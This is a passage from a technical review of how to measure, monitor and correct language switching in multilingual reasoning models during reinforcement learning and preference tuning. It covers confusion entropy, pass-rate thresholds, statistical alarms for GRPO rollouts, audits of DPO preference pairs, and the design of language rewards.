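The example trace scores 79/90, or 0.88. The Chinese word does affect this ratio, but only by about one percentage point. The ratio also depends on how each language divides text into words. Korean attaches particles to nouns, so a Korean sentence usually has fewer words than its English translation. If a six-word Korean sentence corresponds to ten English words and the model writes half of its sentences in each language, the ratio is 6/16, or 38%, rather than 50%.

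### Entropy

Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that also reflects which other languages appear and how the text is divided among them. Their language confusion entropy starts from the share $p(x)$ of lines or words in each language $x$. It treats a set of expected languages $X_1$ differently from the unexpected ones $X_2$:

$$H_C = -\sum_{x\in X_1}\big(1-p(x)\big)\log p(x) \;-\; \sum_{x\in X_2} p(x)\log p(x)$$

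A text entirely in the one expected language scores 0, and higher scores mean more confusion. With natural logarithms and Korean as the only expected language, the example trace scores 0.26 on lines and 0.31 on words.

Entropy rises when the wrong-language text is spread over more languages. A text that is 90% Korean and 10% English scores 0.24. If the same 10% is divided equally among five languages, the score is 0.40. This helps distinguish a model that mixes many languages from one that switches only to English. But detector errors on short lines also tend to be spread across unrelated languages, so they can raise the entropy more than real English does. If the detector labelled the formula in the example trace as Catalan, the line-level entropy would rise from 0.26 to 0.51.

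The formula also doesn't work well for complete switches. If a response to a Korean prompt is entirely in English, the share of Korean is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which makes the entropy infinite. A program that skips languages with a share of zero would instead return 0, the score of a perfect response. Calculating the entropy over many responses together avoids the problem as long as some of the text is in Korean.

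For English prompts that request another language, Chen and colleagues include both English and the requested language in the expected set. If the prompt requests Turkish, the printed formula then gives the same score, 2.85, to text that is 95% Turkish and 5% English and to text that is 5% Turkish and 95% English. But their scores agree well with LPR on such prompts, so their program may not follow the printed formula exactly. A developer who implements the formula should put only the target language in the expected set.

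The table below gives every score for the example trace and for a second version that is identical except that the English line is in Korean.

| Measure | Example trace | With the English line in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | pass | pass |
| Exactly one detected language | probably pass | probably pass |
| Line-level pass rate | fail | pass |
| Word-level pass rate | left out | pass |
| Step-level consistency | 0.89 | 1.00 |
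| Target-word ratio | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Entropy over lines | 0.26 | 0 |
| Entropy over words | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Only the target-word ratio and the word-level entropy reflect the Chinese word in the second version, and both rely on labels for single words, which detectors often get wrong. For most training runs, a reasonable choice is to use step-level consistency, which shows how much text is in the wrong language, together with LPR, which shows the share of responses affected.

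### Separate scores for prompt, trace and answer

A combined score can hide a switch in a short answer. If a model writes a forty-line trace in Korean and a two-line answer in English, 95% of the lines are Korean, but the user gets an English answer. Shafique and Marchisio therefore calculate response consistency twice, once from the detected language $\hat\ell^{\,r}_i$ of the reasoning trace and once from the detected language $\hat\ell^{\,a}_i$ of the answer:

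$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat\ell^{\,r}_i = \ell_i] \qquad \text{AC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat\ell^{\,a}_i = \ell_i]$$

On Chinese mathematics problems, OLMo-3-7B-Think had low thinking consistency (TC) at every level of difficulty, while its answer consistency (AC) fell from 77.6% on the easiest problems to 13.9% on the next level. A score dominated by the thinking trace would have been low throughout, showing little of that fall.

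Zhang and colleagues also test the trace and the answer separately, but they combine the results into one pass or fail. That is enough if both have to be in the target language, but a developer who logs only the combined result cannot tell which part has changed.

The prompt needs a label too, and when a prompt mixes languages, people may disagree about the target language. *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix English and Korean, had six native speakers of one of the two languages judge which language the reply should be in, and kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed. A developer whose users write mixed prompts could do the same or score those prompts separately, so that disputed targets do not count as drift.

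Recording all three languages also makes changes in accuracy easier to interpret. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that the prompt language, the thinking language and the content of the trace all affect accuracy. A model working in another language was usually more accurate when given English translations of Swahili or Telugu traces than when given the originals.

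Accuracy can rise when a model switches languages, as it did in the Ukrainian run. Shafique and Marchisio found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 4.5% of the easiest Swahili problems and 35.7% of those at the next level of difficulty. Between those levels, the share of traces in Swahili fell from 89.9% to 1.9%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the model was surprisingly good at solving harder problems in Swahili.

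Separate averages for accuracy and language can similarly hide whether the correct responses are also in the target language. Wang and colleagues trained one comparison model with a small reward for keeping the whole response in the target language. On French problems, its average SLC was 90.4% and its accuracy was 29.3%, but only 14.6% of its responses were both correct and at least 90% French. About half of its correct responses were therefore less than 90% French, so the share of responses that meet both criteria is also worth logging.

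### What averages over languages hide

A collapse in one language has little effect on an average over many. If a model passes 99% of the time in each of 15 languages and then stops writing Korean, the average is still 92.4%. The fall is even smaller if the average is over prompts and few of them are Korean. An average also doesn't show which languages a model fails in. In the benchmark of Marchisio and colleagues, Llama 2 70B Instruct had an average LPR of 48.3%, but it passed 99.0% of the time in English, 95.7% in Spanish, 0.3% in Arabic and never in Korean.

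An average can also change which model appears to drift least. Shafique and Marchisio compared methods of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the average loss in thinking consistency was 3.8 points with AWQ and 5.4 with GPTQ. But GPTQ was within one point of the best method in six of the eight languages, and AWQ in five. Shafique and Marchisio ranked the methods mainly by these counts because large changes in a few languages can dominate an average.

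Averages over problems of different difficulty have the same weakness. The 7B model wrote 99.2% of its traces in Telugu on the easiest problems and 11.7% at the next level. In Russian, the share fell gradually, from 97.1% on the easiest problems to 86.7% on the hardest. If a developer moves to harder problems during training, consistency may fall even if the model would still respond to the old problems as before. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, choose new training problems each round, keeping those the current model solves only some of the time. Scores from such rollouts are not directly comparable between rounds.

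Drift is therefore best calculated for each language on the same prompts. For a measure $M$ on which higher is better, the drift in language $\ell$ at checkpoint $t$ is

$$D_\ell(t) = M_\ell(0) - M_\ell(t)$$

where checkpoint 0 is the model before training. The detector, the cleaning rules and the sampling temperature also have to stay the same. Reporting the largest $D_\ell$ alongside the average would expose the Korean collapse, as a drift of 99 points in Korean against 6.6 on average.

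### Checking a measure against people

Researchers have mostly compared these measures with one another rather than with human judgements. Chen and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between entropy and the pass rates. Since higher entropy means more confusion, perfect agreement would be −1. At the line level, the correlation was −0.72 when the prompt was in the target language and −0.87 when an English prompt requested another language. At the word level, it was only −0.31 (not statistically significant) and −0.47, respectively. The line-level measures rank models and languages similarly, but all the scores come from automatic labels on the same responses, so part of the agreement may reflect shared errors.

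Wang and colleagues used two detectors to check whether English was hidden in their model's long lines. They ran langdetect on the longest line of each response, then asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 whether that line mixed languages. Depending on the language, langdetect labelled 96.7% to 99.3% of these lines as the target language, and DeepSeek-V3 found mixing in 0.7% to 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence against large-scale hiding. However, the DeepSeek-V3 test looks only for mixing, so a line entirely in English would pass it. The similar overall rates also do not establish that the two detectors agreed about individual lines.

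Human checks can give much less favourable results. *CS-YODAS* (2026) describes an automatic search for code-switching in recorded speech. Reviewers checked 700 of the selected segments and confirmed only 18% as code-switched. After a round of human feedback, 70% of 120 selected segments were correct, with 82.9% correct for Hindi and 55.2% for Arabic. Japanese and Russian had very few confirmed cases, and the annotators and the filter often disagreed about segments whose only foreign words were names. These percentages do not carry over to model output, because the search was for deliberate switching in speech, but they suggest that a measure validated in one language needs testing again in another.

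Raw agreement with human readers is a poor test when switches are rare. Suppose a reader marks 20 of 1,000 responses as switched, and the check also flags 20, but only ten are the same. The reader and the check agree on 98% of the responses, yet half of the flags are wrong and half of the switches are missing. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

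Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. It helps to have two people label the same responses, because a kappa of 0.49 is less worrying if they agree with each other no better than that.

With hand labels for every sentence, like those in the Greek study, a developer could also calculate SLC from human judgements and compare it with the automatic score. But even a perfect count of wrong-language lines would give an English heading the same weight as an unreadable paragraph. The annotators for *OLA* also rated whether a reply in the wrong language would be trivial, uncomfortable or critical. Similar ratings for individual switches would let a developer check whether a fall in the score reflects switches that users mind.

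## Thresholds, sampling and alarms during a training run

A drift score is useful during a training run only if the developer has set two thresholds beforehand. The response threshold is how much text in the wrong language makes a response count as switched, and the alarm threshold is how many switched responses in a sample should make the developer intervene. Papers on multilingual training contain many response thresholds but much less guidance on alarms.

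### Thresholds in published work

Some of the strictest rules come from training rewards. *R3S* (2026), which describes a training method for multilingual reasoning, gives a language reward only if langdetect labels both the trace and the answer as the target language. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a script check and gives mixed text no language reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, describes a penalty for any response that contains a non-English token when the prompt is purely English. Such a response gets the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

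| Threshold | What it decides | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of lines in the target language | Whether a trace counts as consistent in evaluation | Allows for stray words and detector errors; tested from 80% to 95% | Wang and colleagues |
| Rising from 10% to 95% of lines | Whether a correct response earns a bonus in training | The gradual rise is explained, the two end values are not | Wang and colleagues |
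| At least 50% target-language words and more than 10 tokens | Whether a rollout earns a bonus | The length rule prevents very short responses; 50% is simply chosen | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
| At least 50% English words | Whether to discard a rollout and sample again | Simply chosen | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
| At least half Indic characters | Whether an answer counts as Indic script | Simply chosen | Raj and colleagues |
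| At least 20 characters | Whether an answer enters the comparison of rewards by script | Short answers say little about language; tested with other filters | Raj and colleagues |
| At least 2.5% of initial traces in a language | Whether to reward reasoning in that language | The need for some initial use is explained, the figure is not | *GRPO Beyond English* |
| Trace and answer both labelled as the target language | Whether a response earns the language reward | Correct answers should earn full reward only if they are also consistent | *R3S* |
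| No mixing of languages | Whether a response earns the language reward | Mixed text could otherwise score well on meaning alone | *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* |
| No non-English tokens | Whether a response to an English prompt gets a penalty | Prevents mixing | *Nemotron-Cascade* |

These papers share no standard, and their percentages are not directly comparable because some refer to lines and others to words or characters. The Korean example trace from the previous section is 89% Korean by line and 88% by word. It would narrowly fail the 90% rule for lines, easily pass the 50% rule for words and fail any rule that forbids mixing.

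A rule can also be looser or stricter than it sounds. The *R3S* rule depends on langdetect, which labelled the mixed Thai trace as pure Thai. The *Nemotron-Cascade* rule, applied literally, would penalize a correct French translation requested in English, unless the developers had removed such prompts.

Another option is a continuous score with no threshold. *ReasonXL* (2026), which covers reasoning in German, Italian, Spanish and French, gives the trace 60% of the language score and the rest of the output 40%, because the trace makes up most of the text. With those weights, a trace entirely in the right language followed by an answer entirely in the wrong one would still score 0.6.

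Only two of the numerical thresholds in the table were tested against other values. Wang and colleagues measured the share of mathematics responses that were both correct and consistent, at thresholds from 80% to 95% of lines. Between the loosest and strictest thresholds, this share fell from 37.9% to 34.3% for their own method, from 38.2% to 22.9% for the M-Thinker method, and from 31.6% to 27.2% for a simple reward on the language of the whole response. They conclude that their method's advantage does not depend on the threshold. That holds at the stricter values, but M-Thinker was slightly ahead at 80% and the worst of the three at 95%. Reporting results at two or three thresholds is therefore worthwhile.

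The 2.5% rule in *GRPO Beyond English* exists because a reward cannot reinforce a language that the model never uses. If every prompt were equally likely to produce it, a language used 2.5% of the time would appear at least once in about 18% of eight-rollout groups. That may be enough for learning to start, but it doesn't guarantee success. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 24.0% of its traces for Chinese prompts in English, almost ten times the minimum. After training with a reward for English reasoning, it wrote 2.8% in English and 90.2% in Chinese.

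### Calculating an alarm for GRPO

Every GRPO training step produces responses that the developer can check without sampling more. *GRPO Beyond English* uses 500 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts per step.

Suppose a check flags 2% of responses before training, or about ten in 512 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √(512 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.2. A common convention is to raise an alarm three standard deviations above the baseline. That threshold is 10.2 + 9.5 = 19.7, so the alarm goes off at 20 flagged rollouts, or 3.9%.

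However, rollouts for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. A prompt that calls for a lot of code may lead to eight flagged responses at once. If there are $m$ rollouts per prompt and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ rollouts contain only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a baseline rate of $p_0$, the alarm threshold is

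$$p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 512 rollouts to an effective sample of about 114 and raises the alarm threshold to 5.9%.

| Correlation between rollouts for one prompt | Effective sample | Alarm threshold | Flagged rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 3.9% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 301 | 4.4% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 5.9% | 31 |
| 1 | 64 | 7.3% | 38 |

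The developer can calculate the share of each prompt's rollouts that the check flagged, take the standard deviation of those shares across prompts, and divide it by √64. The result replaces the square root in the formula, so the developer doesn't have to guess the correlation. Flags are rare at a 2% baseline, so this estimate needs prompts from many steps. The same method works for step-level consistency and the target-word ratio.

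Ignoring the correlation would cause frequent false alarms. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the count is 6.7 instead of 3.2, and the count would reach 20 or more by chance at roughly 8% of steps, or about 40 times in a 500-step run. Even with independent rollouts, a threshold of 20 would give about two false alarms per run, because the distribution of a small count has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. Correlated flags lengthen that tail further, so a threshold of 31 would probably also give a few false alarms.

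Pooling several steps makes the alarm more reliable. Over five steps with different prompts, the effective sample rises to about 569 and the threshold falls to 3.8%. If the true flagged rate doubled to 4%, a single step would cross its threshold only about one time in seven, while a five-step pool would do so more often than not. Pooling also delays the alarm slightly. Five steps matter little in a run like the Ukrainian one, where the switch took about 150 steps, but more in a run like Gnani.AI's, where groups with both scripts had disappeared by step 40.

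Multilingual runs need to pool rollouts over more steps. The multilingual run in *GRPO Beyond English* draws each prompt's language at random from 11, so each language gets only about 47 rollouts per step. With a 2% baseline and a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for one language would be 15% in a single step. Pooling 20 steps would lower it to 4.9%.

### Setting the baseline

The calculation treats the baseline rate as known, but the developer has to estimate it too. If the check flags 10 of 512 independent responses before training, the true flagged rate could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 3.6%. A few thousand responses give a much more precise estimate. The baseline also has to come from the right checkpoint. Raj and colleagues at first compared their trained model with the wrong supervised checkpoint, which made its gain on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems look like 40.0 points instead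 of 1.5. Nearly all the baseline scores matched, and only the recorded path to the model revealed the mistake.

An alarm set relative to the baseline cannot detect that the baseline is poor. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote only 51.1% of its traces for Chinese prompts in Chinese, and an alarm for changes would never fire if the rate stayed there. A developer who needs Chinese traces should therefore also set a minimum acceptable rate.

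A language switch can also follow a steady or improving score. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes a typical pattern in which the target-word ratio rises briefly, then falls abruptly as accuracy jumps. Someone who checked the ratio only every few hundred steps might see an improvement and then, at the next check, a completed switch.

### Which rollouts to count

The check should count every rollout before the training program removes any. In both of the first-round runs that Raj and colleagues describe, the program discarded groups in which every rollout had the same reward. This removed 22% of responses in the run they examined, and the surviving logs do not record which groups were discarded. The logs also lack step numbers, so they had to infer from average rewards which part of training the files came from. Logging the step, prompt, target language, detector label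 and reward for every rollout would have avoided both problems.

Filtering rollouts by language can hide language switching. In the variant that discards rollouts written mostly in English and samples replacements, the remaining rollouts will look Ukrainian however often the model writes in English. The useful measure in such a run is the share of rollouts that the filter discards.

Training prompts can also get harder during a run, which can raise the flagged rate by itself. In *GRPO Beyond English*, the program makes a task harder whenever more than 70% of that task's last 32 rollouts were correct. A small fixed set of prompts, sampled periodically alongside the rollouts, helps separate this effect from drift.

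The fixed set can also cover languages and tasks that are missing from training, where rollouts from the training prompts alone cannot reveal faults. *GRPO Beyond English* reports that models trained in a single language, with a reward for reasoning in it, used that language in 51.0% of traces for prompts in other languages. Raj and colleagues trained a model on data and rewards for Indian languages only, and it then answered English prompts in Indic scripts.

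### Sampling during DPO

DPO produces no rollouts, so the developer has to generate responses to a fixed set of prompts before training and at regular checkpoints, using the same sampling settings each time.

For a given number of responses, using many prompts is better than sampling many responses per prompt. With a 2% baseline, one response to each of 500 prompts gives an alarm threshold of 3.9%, and one response to each of 200 prompts gives 5.0%. Eight responses to each of 64 prompts, or 512 responses in total, give 5.9% if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. These figures apply to each language separately, so a check on ten languages would need 2,000 to 5,000 responses per checkpoint. Generating them takes substantial compute for long reasoning traces but a modest amount for short answers.

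The prompts should include different tasks, since the Gnani.AI model switched when answering questions about passages but not when translating. They should also set the target language in different ways. In a test by Raj and colleagues, the share of responses in the requested script rose from 38.4% to 90.5% over 20 training steps when the prompt named Hindi explicitly. The share stayed near zero when the wording only implied the language or referred to it indirectly, which prompts that always named the language would not have revealed.

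No interval between checkpoints is obviously best. Sampling ten times in a run of 2,000 steps leaves gaps of 200 steps, which is longer than the Ukrainian model took to switch languages under GRPO. Gnani.AI saved a checkpoint every five steps in one of its GRPO runs. A developer can start with short intervals and lengthen them if nothing changes.

Using the same prompts each time also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the check flags 10 of 500 responses at the start and 22 at a later checkpoint. If the responses are treated as two separate samples, the two counts differ by only about 2.1 standard deviations. But if 13 prompts are newly flagged and one is no longer flagged, comparing the results prompt by prompt gives a difference of (13 − 1)/√(13 + 1) ≈ 3.2 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence of a change.

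### Auditing preference pairs

With DPO, the developer can look for a cause of switching before training begins. This means running the detector on both responses in each pair and counting the four possible combinations. A set of 10,000 pairs for Korean prompts might look like this:

| | Rejected response in Korean | Rejected response in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response in Korean | 8,900 | 300 |
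| Chosen response in another language | 700 | 100 |

The 700 pairs with only the chosen response in another language can train the model away from Korean, and the 300 with only the rejected response in another language can train it towards Korean. In the other 9,000 pairs, the language part of the DPO margin cancels, apart from any difference between two non-Korean languages. The 100 pairs with no Korean are still worth checking, because their prompts may have the wrong target language.

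Detector errors can create many apparent mismatches. If the detector wrongly flags 3% of Korean responses, and its errors on the two responses in a pair are independent, 10,000 pairs written entirely in Korean would put about 291 pairs in each of the mismatched cells. Errors at that rate could explain all 300 pairs that seem to favour Korean, but not all of the 700. Reading a sample from each cell would help show how many of the mismatches are real.

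Each language needs a separate table, since an imbalance in Korean could cancel one in Hindi in a combined table. Other descriptions of the data are a poor substitute. Raj and colleagues classify only 4.6% of their judge's training examples as "multilingual" and the rest as general, code or science, although most came from preference data for Indian languages. These categories do not show how often the chosen and rejected responses were in different languages.

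If the imbalance is real, the developer can remove the 700 pairs, translate their chosen responses into Korean or obtain new Korean responses. Removal is simplest, but it loses useful information if people chose the English responses because they were more accurate. Translation keeps more of that information, as long as the translated responses are still better than the rejected ones.

### What KL divergence, log-probabilities and margins show

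Training programs usually log other measures of change. A language switch can affect these measures, but many other changes can too, so they are not a reliable substitute for a language detector.

If every response is in one language $\ell$, the KL divergence from the reference copy splits into two parts:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = D_{KL}\big(\pi(\ell)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\ell)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\ell\sim\pi}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid\ell)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid\ell)\big)\Big]$$

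The first term on the right side of the equation measures the change in how often the model uses each language, and the second measures the change in what it writes within each language. Suppose the reference copy answers in English 10% of the time and the trained model 90%. The first term is then 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 per response, or only 0.0035 per token in a 500-token response. A slight change in style that added 0.01 per token would contribute 5 to the second term, almost three times the effect of the near-complete switch to English.

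The KL divergence also rises when a change of language is intended. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty slowed their model's move from English to the target language. They therefore replaced the reference copy with the current model whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2, a value they found by experiment. Each reset returns the KL divergence to zero, although the model is still writing in its new language. The runs in *GRPO Beyond English* had no KL penalty, so a developer using the same settings would have to calculate the divergence separately.

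Log-probabilities measure how likely each token is under the model. Their average may rise when a model switches to English because its predictions are more certain in English, but repetition or a more predictable style would have a similar effect. Tokenisation also affects the average, since the same sentence can take more tokens in Thai than in English. In tool calls, a model may fill in a field in a different language from the user's request. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) notes that standard supervised training rewards likely tokens without directly measuring whether field values are in the right language. A single English search term in a long, otherwise correct call would barely change the average log-probability.

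Log-probabilities are more informative when the text stays fixed. A developer can prepare the same answer in Korean and in English, then track the difference between the two log-probabilities across checkpoints. A steady shift towards the English version would be a warning, even before English appears in samples. It would not show why the preference had changed, and the model might never write either version itself.

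DPO programs log the reward margin. If the chosen responses are more often in English than the rejected ones, a switch to English can raise the margin, so training may look successful in the log. Plotting the margin separately for each cell of the audit table is more informative. If the margin grows much faster for the 700 pairs where only the chosen response is in another language than for pairs entirely in Korean, language is probably contributing. This comparison cannot settle the cause, because responses in the two groups might also differ in length or accuracy.

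The average reward in GRPO can be just as misleading, since it would have risen as the Ukrainian run switched to English. None of these measures replaces running a language detector on the model's own text, but they help to date a change and show what else was happening at the time.

### Responding to an alarm

A sensible first step is to read some flagged responses and some that passed, from both the current step and the baseline. A few dozen are often enough to tell whether the flags come from English paragraphs or from code, names or a broken cleaning rule. If many flags are wrong, the developer needs to re-estimate the false-alarm rate before using it to correct the measured switching rate.

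A second detector can test the result on a larger sample. It should work differently from the original, since two fastText models may make the same mistakes. To distinguish Korean from English, counting Hangul and Latin characters is a good choice. If the flagged rate rises with both detectors, a real switch is likely. If it rises with only one, the developer should read the responses on which the detectors disagree.

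If the switch is real, the developer can look for its cause in the data and the rewards. Under GRPO, the developer can compare the rewards of rollouts in different languages for the same prompt. Raj and colleagues divided one early part of the Gnani.AI run into three consecutive chunks. Across these chunks, the average advantage of Latin-script answers grew from 0.062 to 0.150 and then 0.165, while the number of groups with both scripts fell from 232 to 224 and then 175. A file from late in training had only two such groups, too few for a useful comparison, so a developer who waits too long may lose this evidence.

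Returning to a checkpoint from before the rise limits the damage, but training again with the same data and rewards will probably cause the same switch. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tests some possible changes. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 kept the Ukrainian word ratio at 81.2%, compared with 0.3% in the original run, but accuracy was 65.6% instead of 70.9%. Adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones did not prevent the switch, but a mixture of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems kept the ratio at 79.6%, with an accuracy of 63.5%.

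A developer can also use a saved earlier checkpoint as a teacher to recover lost behaviour without discarding the whole later run. When Raj and colleagues trained one model against their judge model, its F1 score on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.4 to 17.7. They then trained it to match the next-token probabilities of its earlier checkpoint, without any task reward. After 20 steps, its F1 score was 47.1, and 83.2% of its answers were at least half in Indic characters. This is only indirect evidence about language switching, because answers also became much longer during training against the judge, which may explain much of the fall.

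The developer can also add a reward for the target language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes linking this reward to the alarm, so that the language requirement becomes stronger when the target-word ratio falls and weaker when it recovers, but does not test this. The alarm is still needed when there is a language reward. In the Gnani.AI run that included one, the share of responses in the requested script on a translated instruction-following test fell from 95.1% to 84.6%, even though the model followed the instructions better than before.

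## Turning the check into a training signal

In GRPO, a language reward makes the detector's score part of each rollout's reward, so a response in the target language can get a higher advantage than an equally correct one in English. In preference tuning, the developer can use the detector's labels to decide which response in a pair to reject.

Published rewards differ in which text they score, how large the language term is, and how it is combined with the other rewards. An additive term rewards a response for using the target language even if its answer is wrong, while a gated term does so only if the answer is correct.

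### Additive rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* adds a language term directly to the final reward, on both reasoning problems and general prompts. The term is the proportion of words in the reasoning trace that are in the target language. If a correct answer earns 1, a trace entirely in the target language also earns 1. Raising the proportion from 80% to 90% adds 0.1 to the reward, even though the trace is still mixed. Because the term covers only the trace, it puts no direct pressure on the language of the final answer.

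*Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a yes-or-no check instead. The developers had often seen English, Chinese and Russian words mixed in early runs. Their program removes LaTeX and code blocks from the problem, the trace and the answer, then runs a fastText classifier on each. If all three labels match, the response gets an extra 0.1. Correct formatting earns another 0.1 and a correct answer 0.9, while a response close to the length limit loses up to 0.1. A badly formatted response gets 0 and is not graded further. The report does not make the language bonus depend on a correct answer.

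Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. Without these translations, the bonus would have gone almost entirely to English responses to English problems. The system prompt, an instruction placed before every problem, told the model to write its thoughts and summary in the language of the task.

In this design the detector also sets the target language by labelling the problem. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same problem, which limits the harm from a wrong label. If fastText mistakes a short Spanish problem for Portuguese, every Spanish rollout loses the bonus and their relative rewards stay the same. The error matters only if some rollout is labelled Portuguese and receives the bonus.

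Raj and colleagues at Gnani.AI left the trace free and scored only the answer after it. For a prompt $x$ and completion $y$ with answer $y_{\text{ans}}$, their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}}(x,y) + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}}(x,y_{\text{ans}}) - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}}(y)$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the share of the prompt's instructions that the response satisfies, and $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the share of answer words in the target script. A language detector separates languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi. If it returns "unknown", the program skips the language term. $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalises repetition in both the trace and the answer, and a malformed or abandoned answer gets −0.25. On a prompt with four instructions, following each one adds 0.25, slightly less than writing the whole answer in the right script adds.

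This reward applied only to Indian-language instruction-following tasks, which made up 3,179 of the 15,300 training examples. Raj and colleagues kept another 1,509 English prompts in the mixture so that the model would still answer English prompts in English.

The language check can also be the entire reward. *TLPO* (2026), a paper on correcting language confusion token by token, includes a GRPO comparison run in which a response scores +1 if it contains no confusion and −1 if it does. The paper tests two treatments of English. One counts any English as confusion unless English is the target language. The other treats English as neutral, which protects technical terms but, taken literally, would also leave a response written entirely in English unpenalized.

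### Gated rewards and vetoes

*GRPO Beyond English*, a paper by researchers at Apple, gives a language reward only for correct answers. A correct answer receives 1, plus 0.5 for the required format and 0.5 if langdetect identifies the trace as being in the rewarded language. A wrong answer receives 0, whatever its format or language. The paper reports that this avoided the collapse and the overfitting to the format reward seen in preliminary runs on low-resource languages.

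Wang and colleagues also gate their bonus, but make it much smaller. A response with the wrong format or detected repetition gets 0. Otherwise a wrong answer gets 0.1, a correct one gets 1, and a correct one whose trace has enough lines in the target language gets 1.1. The required share of lines rises during training.

Some designs give no reward for a correct answer in the wrong language. *LANG* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for training multilingual reasoning, gives a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct, the format is right, and langdetect labels both the trace and the answer as the language of the question. All other responses get 0.

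Zhang and colleagues go further and penalise it. Their language term is 0 if both the trace and the answer pass their single-language check, and −1 otherwise. The total reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format or the language check fails} \\ R_{\text{acc}}\,(1 + R_{\text{cta}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 assigns $R_{\text{cta}}$, between 0 and 1, by comparing the intermediate results in the trace with those in one of the model's own correct English traces for the same problem. A correct Thai response can therefore earn up to 2 and a wrong one earns 0, while a correct English response to a Thai question gets −1. The language penalty overrides the other rewards instead of adding to them, as does the *Nemotron-Cascade* penalty for non-English tokens.

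| Design | Text checked | How it identifies the language | Language term | Effect of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Trace | Word by word | Share of words, 0 to 1 | Term still paid |
| *Magistral* | Problem, trace and answer | fastText | 0.1 | Term still paid |
| Raj and colleagues | Answer | Script of each word, with a language detector | 0.3 × share of words | Term still paid |
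| *GRPO Beyond English* | Trace | langdetect | Half the correctness reward | No term |
| Wang and colleagues | Each line of the trace | langdetect | 0.1 above a rising threshold | No term |
| Fan and colleagues | Trace and answer | langdetect | Condition for any reward | Reward is 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Trace and answer | langdetect, one language only | 0 or −1 | Right language 0, wrong language −1 |

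### How large the term has to be

The earlier group of eight rollouts for a Ukrainian question makes it possible to calculate the size a language term needs. Two of its four Ukrainian rollouts are correct ($p_T = 0.50$), and so are three of its four English ones ($p_E = 0.75$). The formula for the summed advantages holds for any reward, with mean rewards in place of accuracies, so the update favours Ukrainian only if Ukrainian rollouts have the higher mean. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, an additive bonus $b$ raises the Ukrainian mean from $p_T$ to $p_T + b$. It breaks even when

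$$p_T + b = p_E \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = p_E - p_T = 0.75 - 0.50 = 0.25$$

A gated bonus goes only to the correct Ukrainian rollouts and raises their mean to $p_T(1+b)$. It breaks even when

$$p_T(1+b) = p_E \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{p_E}{p_T} - 1 = \frac{0.75}{0.50} - 1 = 0.5$$

To stop the pressure towards English, an additive bonus therefore has to equal the accuracy gap, and a gated bonus has to equal the accuracy ratio minus one. Only a larger bonus pushes the model back towards Ukrainian.

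In this group, a bonus of 0.1 slows the model's move towards English but is too small to stop it under either design. With an additive bonus, the mean reward is 0.60 in Ukrainian and 0.75 in English, and the Ukrainian advantages total −0.63. With a gated bonus, the Ukrainian mean is 0.55 and the Ukrainian advantages total −0.79, compared with −1.03 without any bonus.

A gated bonus is weakest where it is most needed, because a model that rarely solves problems in a language rarely receives the bonus there. In tests by Park and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B solved 53.8% of Ukrainian GSM8K questions and 80.2% of English ones before training. If rollouts in each language matched these accuracies, the break-even bonus would be 0.26 for an additive design and 0.49 for a gated one. OLMo-2-1B solved 6.6% in Korean and 70.8% in English, so its break-even bonus would be 0.64 for an additive design and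 9.7 for a gated one. These figures are rough because they use accuracy on English questions as a stand-in for the accuracy of English rollouts on Ukrainian or Korean questions.

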